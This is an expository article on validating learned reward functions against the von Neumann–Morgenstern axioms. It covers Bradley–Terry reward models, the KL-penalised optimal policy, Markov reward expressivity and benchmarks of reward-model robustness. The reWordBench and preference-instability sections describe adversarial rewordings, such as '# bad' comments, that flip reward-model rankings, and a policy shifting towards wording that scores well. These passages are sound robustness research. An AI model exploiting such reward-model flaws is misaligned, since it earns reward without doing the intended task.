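# Validating learned reward functions against decision-theoretic axioms before training

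## Reward functions, preferences and the axioms of rational choice

A reward function assigns a number to behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that its behaviour earns as much reward as possible. For a board game, the reward function can give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Nobody can write such a simple rule for a helpful answer or considerate driving, so developers often learn the reward function from judgements instead. People, or AI models standing in for them, compare examples of behaviour, and developers fit a neural network, called the reward model, to those comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to train another system to score well on the reward model.

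Training is expensive, and flaws in the reward model carry over into the trained model, so checking the reward model beforehand is attractive. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard that seems suited to this check. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out a short list of axioms, now called the vNM axioms, that a person's preferences must satisfy for that person to count as rational.

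### States, trajectories and returns

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A simple policy for the thermostat is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

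A trajectory τ is one complete course of behaviour, with its states and actions in order. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards receive. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.9, and just as much when γ = 1. The environment and the policy may both involve chance, so one policy can lead to many trajectories. Designers therefore score a policy by its expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)].

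Return in reinforcement learning corresponds to negative cost in control theory and to utility in utility theory, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The correspondence with utility theory makes the axioms relevant to reward functions. A trajectory is an outcome, its return is the utility of that outcome, and a policy is a gamble over outcomes.

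*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car example from Knox and MacGlashan (2024). A successful drive has return 10, staying parked has return 0, and a crash has return −50. If setting off leads to success with probability 90% and to a crash with probability 10%, its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward function therefore ranks a certain success first, setting off second, staying parked third and a certain crash last.

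The setup is usually simpler for language models. The state is a prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the reward model gives the finished response a single score, r(x, y). The trajectory has one step, developers normally leave out discounting, and the return equals the score.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In the commonest set-up a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how choices depend on scores, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the chance that a judge prefers i to j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). With the strengths written as exponentials, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), this becomes

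P(i ≻ j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the data, where y_c is the response the rater chose and y_r is the one the rater rejected. The loss is about 0.05 for a pair that the network ranks correctly by a margin of 3, and about 3.05 if it ranks the pair incorrectly by the same margin. As Lambert points out, only differences in score matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predicted probability.

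The formula is a hypothesis about how people choose, and it can be wrong. When the items are short clips of behaviour, the standard version takes each clip's score to be the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a counterexample with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash, so there is no penalty yet. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash but loses some reward for a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would probably prefer the second because they judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available in that situation. The paper reports better results with a regret-based model of choice than with one based on summed reward. If a developer fits summed rewards to choices that people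 made by regret, the resulting numbers can't be interpreted as the formula assumes.

### From the reward model to a policy

Reinforcement learning then samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards those that score well. Developers rarely let it do so freely. They start from an already capable policy, π_ref, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. For a fixed prompt, the quantity to maximise is

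E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few steps. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the task of minimising the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Then π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z is itself a probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise equals the divergence of π from that distribution, minus log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

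π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

or, leaving out the normalising constant, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

If two responses start out equally likely and differ by 1 in reward, the best policy makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A constant added to every reward cancels out in Z, but doubling every reward has exactly the same effect as halving β. The formula gives the optimum of the objective, which actual training only approaches through samples and small updates.

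### The four axioms

The preferences discussed so far compare individual responses or trajectories. The vNM axioms concern preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains why lotteries are needed. If someone ranks x above y and y above z, we still don't know whether they prefer y to an even chance of x or z, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. For example, everyone may agree that arriving is better than staying parked and that staying parked is better than crashing, but this doesn't determine how much risk of crashing is worth taking to arrive.

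Write A ≿ B when A is at least as good as B, A ∼ B when the two are equally good, and pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms, for all lotteries A, B and C, are:

- Completeness: A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1.

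*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains the axioms in everyday terms. Completeness allows a person to like an apple and a banana equally, but it rules out having no view on how two things compare, as someone might with justice and mercy. Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle.

Independence is the axiom that has historically met with scepticism. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same chance of heads. Both pay chocolate on tails, but on heads one pays the apple and the other the banana. Independence requires the person to choose the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it landed tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it landed heads, the person would rather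 have the apple.

Continuity requires a break-even probability, or indifference point. In the driving example, this is the chance of success at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked. A person who would rather arrive than stay parked, but who refuses any risk of a crash, however small, breaks this axiom. Many people say they refuse any such risk, but few behave accordingly when they drive.

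The expected-utility theorem ties the axioms to numbers. A preference relation satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and such that the utility of any lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

u(p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The function u is unique up to scale and shift, so any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

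The proof constructs u from indifference points. In the car example, success is the best outcome and has utility 1, while a crash is the worst and has utility 0. The utility of staying parked is the success probability p at which the gamble is exactly as good as parking. With returns of 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, this requires 10p − 50(1−p) = 0, so p = 5/6. Multiplying the utilities 1, 5/6 and 0 by 60 and subtracting 50 gives back the original returns. A drive with a 90% chance of success has utility 0.9, which is more than 5/6, so it is better than staying parked on either scale.

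In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) define rewards as weighted sums of measured outcomes, such as trip time and cost. They note that only the direction of the weight vector matters, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no ranking. In practice, the freedoms to rescale and to shift rewards both have limits. In the penalised formula above, rescaling the reward changes the trained policy unless β changes with it. Adding a constant to the reward of every whole trajectory is harmless, but Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, state that adding one to every step is safe only if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. His grid-world example, in which an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, violates this condition. Adding 2 to every step would make each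 step worth +1, so the agent would earn more reward by wandering forever than by reaching the goal.

### Coherence and correctness

In his slides, Knox compares the numbers from the driving example with a human ranking and marks the gamble's expected return of 4 as a mismatch. Most passengers would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Yet the reward function breaks no axiom, since it ranks every pair of lotteries, its rankings are transitive, and it has a definite indifference point at 5/6. Any reward function that gives each trajectory a finite return satisfies the vNM axioms if lotteries are ranked by expected return.

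A set of preferences is coherent if it satisfies the axioms, whatever the preferences are for. Coherence is different from correctness, which requires a reward function's ranking to agree with the preferences of the people it is meant to serve. Much of the literature on reward design calls correctness "alignment". Muslimani and colleagues define reward alignment as the extent to which a reward function preserves human preferences, and Knox reserves "perfectly aligned" for a function that orders outcome distributions as the stakeholder does.

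Coherence alone doesn't determine whether the car should take the 90% gamble. If a crash returns −500 instead of −50, the gamble is worth −41 and the car stays parked. The choice changes at a crash return of −90, and reward functions on either side of that value are equally coherent. Telling the −50 and −500 functions apart requires a question about risk, because comparisons between sure outcomes would hardly distinguish them. If raters unanimously prefer parking to crashing, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts their choices almost perfectly with either function.

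Whether a reward function is correct also depends on whose preferences it should represent. For a car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among the stakeholders, and expect the weight of their interests to vary with the place and the vehicle. Each person's preferences may also be incoherent. Lambert notes that preferences drift over time and depend on how the options are displayed, and that measured preferences may not be transitive. If preferences violate an axiom, the theorem rules out any utility function whose expected value reproduces them in full. A coherent reward function can then match only a revised version of those preferences, and somebody has to decide how to revise them. Even when preferences are coherent, whether a reward that depends only on the latest step can express them depends on a further axiom about time.

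### What a test could examine

A check can examine the source preferences, the fitted reward function or the trained policy, and the same check means something different for each.

The source preferences, which are the choices that people or AI judges made, can violate the axioms. For example, a rater may choose A over B, B over C and C over A. A developer who finds many such cycles knows that the preferences are inconsistent before fitting a reward function to them.

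The fitted reward function is a network that returns a number for any input. Ranking outcomes by these numbers can't produce cycles, so there is no point testing for them, but it is still useful to check whether the function ranks the parked car above the 90% gamble. Knox and colleagues argue for evaluating a reward function in this way, independently of the algorithm that will later maximise it.

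A common way to evaluate a reward function is to observe the trained policy, which shows what the function leads to in practice. Muslimani and colleagues object that this requires a full training run and tempts designers to tune the reward to one algorithm or one configuration of the environment. Bad behaviour after training also does not by itself show that the reward function is flawed, because under the penalised formula the policy depends on π_ref and β as well as on r. Before training, a developer can examine only the comparisons and the fitted function.

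## Why a numerical reward satisfies the axioms automatically

Every reward function that gives finite returns satisfies the four vNM axioms, so a developer can confirm on paper that a fitted one does. Because the reward function already supplies the numbers, the proof needs only the easy direction of the expected-utility theorem, which derives the axioms from numerical utilities in a few lines of algebra.

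### The proof, axiom by axiom

Let G(x) be the return of trajectory x, and let lottery A give trajectory xᵢ with probability aᵢ. The expected return of A is U(A) = a₁G(x₁) + a₂G(x₂) + …, and A ≿ B means that U(A) ≥ U(B). In the mixture pA + (1−p)C, trajectory xᵢ has probability paᵢ + (1−p)cᵢ. Multiplying each probability by its return and adding up gives

U(pA + (1−p)C) = pU(A) + (1−p)U(C).

The axioms follow from this equation and from ordinary facts about real numbers.

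- Completeness: U(A) and U(B) are real numbers, and of any two real numbers one is at least as large as the other.
- Transitivity: if U(A) ≥ U(B) and U(B) ≥ U(C), then U(A) ≥ U(C).
- Independence: the mixtures compare as pU(A) + (1−p)U(C) ≥ pU(B) + (1−p)U(C). Subtracting the shared term and dividing by p, which is positive, leaves U(A) ≥ U(B). The same steps work in reverse, so each inequality holds exactly when the other does.
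- Continuity: suppose U(A) ≥ U(B) ≥ U(C). If U(A) = U(C), all three lotteries are equally good and any p will do. Otherwise p = (U(B) − U(C)) / (U(A) − U(C)) lies between 0 and 1 and makes the mixture worth exactly U(B).

With the driving returns of 10, 0 and −50, the last formula gives 50/60, or 5/6, the indifference point from the previous section.

The argument does not depend on where G came from, so a network with random weights satisfies the axioms just as a network fitted to a million careful judgements does. The discount factor and the number of steps don't matter either, because the proof uses only the final return of each trajectory.

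The axioms are guaranteed to hold only when returns are finite. If a designer gives a crash a return of −∞ to rule out any risk of one, every gamble with any chance of a crash has an expected return of −∞. Continuity then fails, as it does for a person who refuses all risk. Independence fails too, because success is better than parking, but adding a one-in-a-million chance of a crash to both makes them equally bad. This exception rarely matters for language models, because a reward model that scores whole responses returns finite numbers. It can matter for tasks without a time limit or discounting, such as the grid world in which an agent earns +1 per step for wandering forever.

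### Reversing every sign

Multiplying every return in the driving example by −1 gives a reward function that no passenger would want.

| Option | Original return | Reversed return |
|---|---|---|
| Certain success | 10 | −10 |
| Setting off (90% success, 10% crash) | 4 | −4 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 |
| Certain crash | −50 | 50 |

The reversed function ranks the crash first and the successful drive last, but it still passes all four axioms because the proof applies to any finite numbers. Its indifference point is also the same, since −10p + 50(1−p) = 0 gives p = 5/6. However, with the reversed returns the car sets off when the chance of success is below 5/6, rather than above it as with the original returns.

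An ordinary mistake could produce such a function. If a developer swaps the columns for chosen and rejected responses, the training loss becomes −log σ(r(x, y_r) − r(x, y_c)), and a network that can represent −r as easily as r will learn −r. The loss falls as low as it would with the correct labels. An axiom check gives the same result before and after the swap, so it can't detect the mistake.

### A machine-checked version

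*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 18 May 2025) formalises the expected-utility theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The paper presents reward learning "with provable guarantees" as one application, so it is a good case for seeing what machine checking can add to validating a reward function.

The clearest result is a short theorem by Li, which shows that a preference defined by comparing expected utilities satisfies independence for any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes. Like the algebra above, the Lean proof expands the expected utility of each mixture, removes the common term, and multiplies or divides by the mixing probability. The theorem requires only that u give each outcome a real number, so it also covers the reversed driving reward. Li introduces this code as a check that such preferences satisfy all the axioms, but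 the printed theorem covers only independence.

Li also shows that the usual independence axiom is equivalent to two conditions, one for strict preference and one for indifference, that are easier to use in a proof assistant. Li separately confirms that utility is unique up to scale and shift. Both results are sound, and neither depends on continuity.

The formalisation states continuity incorrectly. A ≻ B means that A is strictly better than B. Li's condition applies whenever A ≿ B ≿ C and A ≻ C, and it requires some mixture of A and C to be strictly better than B and another to be strictly worse. If B is A itself, some mixture of A and C must be strictly better than A, even though C is worse than A, and independence rules that out. So the printed axioms hold only for someone who is indifferent between all lotteries, and the driving reward fails them. Requiring A ≻ B ≻ C, and handling the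 two end cases separately, would fix this. Lean doesn't detect the error because it checks whether conclusions follow from the definitions, and a theorem can be valid even if almost no preferences satisfy its conditions.

The part on reward learning has a different weakness. Li writes that the paper proves completeness and transitivity for learned reward models under stated conditions on the data. In the code, the statement to this effect begins with the keyword "axiom", which tells Lean to accept it without proof, and an appendix acknowledges this. The conditions are also much weaker than their names suggest:

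- "Coverage" requires the dataset to contain at least one comparison.
- "Consistency" forbids the dataset from containing both A over B and B over A. A dataset with A over B, B over C and C over A meets it.
- "Fit" requires the preferred lottery in each comparison to have an expected utility at least as high as the other's. A reward function that gives every outcome the same score fits any dataset.
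- "Compliance" with the vNM axioms covers completeness and transitivity, and leaves out independence and continuity.

A reward function that has learned nothing therefore meets every condition. None of the conditions is necessary. If a model's preferences come from comparing expected utilities, completeness and transitivity follow from the ordering of the real numbers, whatever the data contain. Li could have proved this in a line or two. Assuming it instead is risky because in Lean the formula that links a model's preferences to its utilities is only a default, which a user can replace. If a user replaces it with a relation that ranks one lottery above another and leaves the rest uncompared, the assumed axiom implies that an incomplete relation is complete, and Lean can prove any statement from that contradiction.

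The printed code for extracting utilities from preferences is also a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, but the comments beside it list example outputs such as 0.85 for Apple shares and 0.72 for Microsoft shares.

Li's definition of an AI system with "aligned" preferences shows why someone still has to read the definitions. Under the deference rule described in the appendix, if people consider A at least as good as B, the AI should too. The code reverses the options, so when people consider B at least as good as A, the AI must consider A at least as good as B. A separate safety rule requires that, for every lottery with a chance of catastrophe, the AI consider some lottery at least as good, but the risky lottery itself meets that requirement. Once someone repairs the continuity condition, the reversed driving reward counts as aligned with a passenger who holds the original preferences,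 and the original reward does not.

### When the automatic pass fails

The proof assumes that each outcome has one fixed return and that the system ranks lotteries by expected return. Either assumption can fail in practice, and an axiom check can then find violations.

A reward model for text scores descriptions, and one outcome can have many descriptions. Suppose a model gives 0 to "the car stays parked", 6 to "the car remains in its parking space", and 4 to setting off. Parking then ranks below setting off under the first description and above it under the second. If the developer treats the two sentences as different outcomes, every axiom holds, because the network gives each sentence a single number. If the developer treats them as the same outcome, the ranking is inconsistent. The axioms don't specify which descriptions count as the same outcome, so the test is meaningful only after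 the developer decides this.

The score can also depend on the other options shown. A language model that grades several responses at once may give the same response an 8 beside a weak alternative and a 6 beside a strong one. A pairwise judge, which never assigns separate scores, can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A network that scores each response separately avoids both problems.

Sampling noise has a similar effect. Many language-model judges write their reasoning before scoring, and the reasoning differs between runs. Suppose two options have average scores of 4 and 0, and each run adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single comparison then ranks them in the wrong order about 17% of the time. If the developer averages 16 runs for each option, this happens less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The long-run average is a fixed number, so a ranking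 by that average satisfies the axioms even though individual runs do not.

Updates to the reward model can produce a cycle in the logged preferences even when every version is coherent. Suppose the old version ranks A above B above C, and the new version ranks B above C above A. A log that records A over B before the update, and B over C and C over A after it, contains a cycle. A developer who finds a cycle should check the version numbers before concluding that the model is incoherent.

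The other assumption fails when the objective is not an expectation. Safety-minded designers sometimes score a policy by its worst tail, for example by the average return in the worst fifth of cases. For the 90% gamble, half of that fifth are crashes and half are successes, so the score is (−50 + 10)/2 = −20. Staying parked scores 0, so it is preferred. But if each option is mixed 50–50 with a certain crash, crashes fill the worst fifth of both mixtures, both score −50, and the preference for parking disappears. This violates independence, an axiom that Bowling and colleagues connect with risk-averse objectives. Completeness and transitivity still hold because the worst-tail score is a single number, and continuity holds because the score changes smoothly with the probabilities.

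The penalised objective that developers use to train language models, E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), can violate independence even when the reward function satisfies every axiom, because the KL penalty means the objective is not a plain expectation. Take two responses with the same reward r, each with probability 1/2 under π_ref. A policy that always gives the same one of these responses scores r − β log 2, whichever it gives. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability is identical to π_ref, so it incurs no penalty and scores r. Independence would require this mixture to be exactly as good as either response.

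### How much rewording changes the scores

Researchers have measured the effect of wording more directly than any of these other problems. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from RewardBench, a standard benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, and changes the inputs in 28 ways that should not alter the ranking. Some changes are mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and a third group targets code, mathematics or safety. Most changes apply to both responses, so a loss of style should affect them equally.

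The tests covered ten leading reward models on RewardBench, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. All types and sizes lost accuracy, and under many of the more adversarial changes they fell below the 50% expected from guessing. In the mathematics problems, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the incorrect one under a heading. Swapping these formats lowered one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

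Many of these changes go well beyond rewording. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program, for instance, and a model that falls for it has a fault other than sensitivity to paraphrase. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own by a standard method and reported the effect of paraphrasing separately:

| Category | Original accuracy | Accuracy after all changes | Loss from paraphrasing alone |
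|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

The last column comes closest to testing whether an outcome always gets the same score. It gives only a minimum for reversed preferences, because a pair that changes from wrong to right cancels one that changes from right to wrong. A loss of 5 points therefore means at least 5% of pairs changed order. Some of those reversals may be legitimate, though, because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. A language model wrote them, and the researchers did only a small manual check.

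Training can reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues added a penalty on the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's score. The average loss from paraphrasing chat fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but accuracy on the original chat pairs also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. The loss from paraphrasing difficult chat fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points. When they used the more robust model to pick the best of 64 responses or to choose training examples, a language-model judge preferred the results in up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model. The penalty can't be the only training goal, because a constant reward function would satisfy it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same benchmark to compare other robust training methods on reward models built from Gemma and Qwen.

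Paraphrases chosen at random may also understate the risk. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts only from pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, then uses the model's gradients in up to 15 rounds of search for a rewording that reverses the ranking. This search is closer to reinforcement learning, where the policy shifts towards any wording that scores well.

Robotics allows a cleaner experiment because the behaviour can stay fixed while only the description of the goal changes. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. Three language models screened the paraphrases, and the researchers dropped any that at least one model flagged as changing the meaning. In a sample of 210, the screening caught 24 of the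 25 paraphrases that human annotators had flagged.

The models scored each recording from 1 to 5 for progress towards the goal. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as failure, and 4 and 5 as success. The researchers measured how often the same recording received both verdicts when the goal was worded differently. When the paraphrases only replaced words with synonyms, this happened for 15% of recordings with GPT-5.1, 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the paraphrases described the desired end state instead of the action, or the reverse, the figures rose to 30%, 16% and 61%. Two smaller models trained to score robot behaviour stayed between 3% and 11% throughout.

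These percentages rise with the number of paraphrases the researchers tried, because each one is another chance for a contradiction. The rate per paraphrase is lower. For GPT-5.1, a single change between action and end state reversed the original verdict about 10% of the time.

The more stable model was also not always the more accurate one. With synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself less often than Gemini 3 Flash (on 5% of recordings, compared with 27%), but its average error against the human scores was larger (1.0 points, compared with 0.7). Contradictions still mattered when Jeung and colleagues used the models to select the best of several recordings. Models with more contradictions chose worse behaviour than others with a similar average error.

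*Poolwise* (2026) tested reward models with three rewordings of each prompt and reports a more reassuring reliability of 0.97 for one model with 8 billion parameters. On the usual definition, this means that wording accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores. The figure covers only changes to the prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues also reworded the responses.

Scores can also be highly reliable overall while responses with similar scores often change places. If wording adds independent, normally distributed noise, then at a reliability of 0.97, two responses a full standard deviation apart almost never change places, but two responses a tenth of a standard deviation apart do so about a third of the time. Reinforcement learning often involves choosing between several good responses to the same prompt, so a developer should measure stability on pairs with similar scores as well as across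 the whole dataset.

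## Goals that no reward function can express

A finished reward function satisfies the vNM axioms automatically, but the axioms still restrict which goals a reward function can represent. Preferences that satisfy them assign a utility to every trajectory. Reinforcement learning usually needs a more specific kind of function, a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step and adds up along the trajectory. Some ordinary goals assign a utility to every trajectory but can't be expressed as a Markov reward.

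### An axiom about time

Bowling and colleagues point out that the four axioms already provide a kind of reward. If h is the finite history of steps so far and h·t is that history followed by a single step t, the reward for t can be the change in utility it brings, u(h·t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the right total, but calculating them requires a complete memory of the past.

To obtain a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The idea is that placing the same step in front of two futures should only rescale how much better one is than the other, by a factor γ(t) that depends on the step alone. The axiom expresses this through lotteries. For all lotteries A and B and every step t,

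1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A.

When γ(t) = 1, both sides are even coin tosses between the same two futures, and they differ only in which future the step delays. A person who satisfies the axiom doesn't mind which one is delayed, even if one future is far better than the other.

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that expected utility represents the preferences and

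u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with the empty history worth 0. The main step of the proof is short. Let r(t) be the utility of t on its own, and apply the axiom with A = h and B = the empty history. Taking utilities of both sides and multiplying by 1+γ(t) gives u(t·h) + 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. Unlike a utility, it can't be shifted by a constant, as the grid-world example showed.

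Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already found related results using an axiom called memorylessness. Under this axiom, adding the same past t before two futures A and B never changes their ranking, so A ≿ B if and only if t·A ≿ t·B. They also describe two stronger conditions, each of which simplifies the utility further.

| Condition added to the vNM axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h |
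|---|---|
| None | Any number for each history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) positive |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity (each part of a trajectory contributes independently) | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness (only the start and end states matter) | φ(end state) − φ(start state), for some function φ |

Chess, where only the final position counts, satisfies the last condition, but figure skating doesn't. Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. Strictly, the equivalence requires γ(t) to be positive, because after a step with γ(t) = 0 all futures are equally good, regardless of how they ranked before it.

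*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gave an earlier decision-theoretic defence of a discount that varies from step to step. It compares pairs of a starting state and a policy instead of trajectories. Four of its seven axioms are a version of the vNM axioms. The other three require indifference between policies that behave identically, consistency between plans and later choices, and a fading influence of the distant future. Together, the seven axioms lead to the same kind of formula, with a discount that depends on the state and action and may exceed 1 at some steps.

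Pitis's Cliff Example shows why one fixed discount is not enough. An agent walks along a cliff forever. Staying on the low path is worth 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis derives the rewards that fit the values of the low path and four routes that involve jumping down. With γ = 0.9, those rewards make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which ranks the middle path above the high path when it should rank below. This reversal occurs for every fixed discount below 1.

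Pitis also proves that a reward function with a fixed discount γ can always reproduce the best policy. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Setting the reward to U*(s, a) minus γ times the expected optimal utility of the next state makes the best policy optimal under that reward. The reward can still rank the other policies wrongly, as in the Cliff Example, so it is safe only if training reaches the optimum.

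### Exactly one coffee

Suppose someone wants exactly one coffee today. A day with one coffee has utility 1, and any other day has utility 0. If the person ranks lotteries over days by expected utility, their preferences satisfy the vNM axioms.

Let t be a coffee now, h₁ a future with one coffee and h₂ a future with none. Then t·h₁ contains two coffees and t·h₂ contains one, so

u(t·h₁) − u(t·h₂) = 0 − 1 = −1, while u(h₁) − u(h₂) = 1 − 0 = 1.

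The formula for Markov rewards requires the first difference to equal γ(t) times the second, so γ(t) would have to be −1. The theorem allows only discounts from 0 to 1. Allowing discounts above 1 wouldn't help, because the first coffee reverses the ranking of the two futures, and multiplying by a positive number can't reverse a ranking.

The same result follows for a two-step day without the theorem. Let c be the reward for a step with coffee and n the reward for a step without, with discounts γ_c and γ_n. Two steps without coffee must be worth 0, so n(1 + γ_n) = 0 and n = 0. Two steps with coffee must also be worth 0, so c(1 + γ_c) = 0 and c = 0. Every day is then worth 0, including those with exactly one coffee.

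The designer can repair this by recording "has had coffee" in the state. The reward can then be +1 for the first coffee and −1 for the second, so without discounting, one coffee totals 1 and two total 0. If a third coffee is possible, the state must also record "has had more than one", so that any further coffee earns 0. Otherwise the third coffee would also earn −1, bringing the total to −1 and ranking three coffees below none.

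The repair works because both futures now begin in a state where the person has already had coffee. From that state, h₁ is worth −1 and h₂ is worth 0. Adding the first coffee to the start of each future leaves their difference at −1, so γ(t) = 1 satisfies the axiom.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this kind of repair whenever preferences depend on the past. Pitis gives a general construction, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. But recording ten independent yes-or-no facts about the past multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and Pitis notes that his construction may need uncountably many states even when the original task has finitely many. The system must also be able to observe the record of the past, or it can't act on the reward.

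In language-model training, the prompt often contains the conversation so far, so a reward model can give a lower score to a safety warning that repeats one from an earlier reply. Goals that depend on earlier steps are a bigger problem when the reward model sees only a single step. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that much work on reward learning builds models of this type, and so implicitly assumes that a Markov reward can express the task.

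Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. One is a reward machine, which has a finite number of internal states that track relevant events and determine the reward, as the coffee record does. Another is linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each can express some rankings of policies that a Markov reward can't, and some that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of the 17 are too hard to optimise in general.

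### Sets and rankings of policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from tasks instead of axioms. A designer might specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. The paper proves that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express in certain environments.

One of their counterexamples concerns choices that depend on each other. In a simple version, a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. A policy is acceptable if it presses different colors in the two rooms. The return of any policy is a sum of one contribution from each room. The two acceptable policies together use each button in each room once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same combined return, so the acceptable policies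 can't both do better than the unacceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. As in the coffee example, recording the last button pressed would fix it.

Whether a Markov reward can express a task also depends on how strictly the designer defines it. Suppose every policy is acceptable except choosing blue in both rooms. If the three acceptable policies must all be optimal, the fourth is optimal too, so no Markov reward expresses the task. If they only have to beat the fourth, a reward of 0 for red and −1 for blue is enough.

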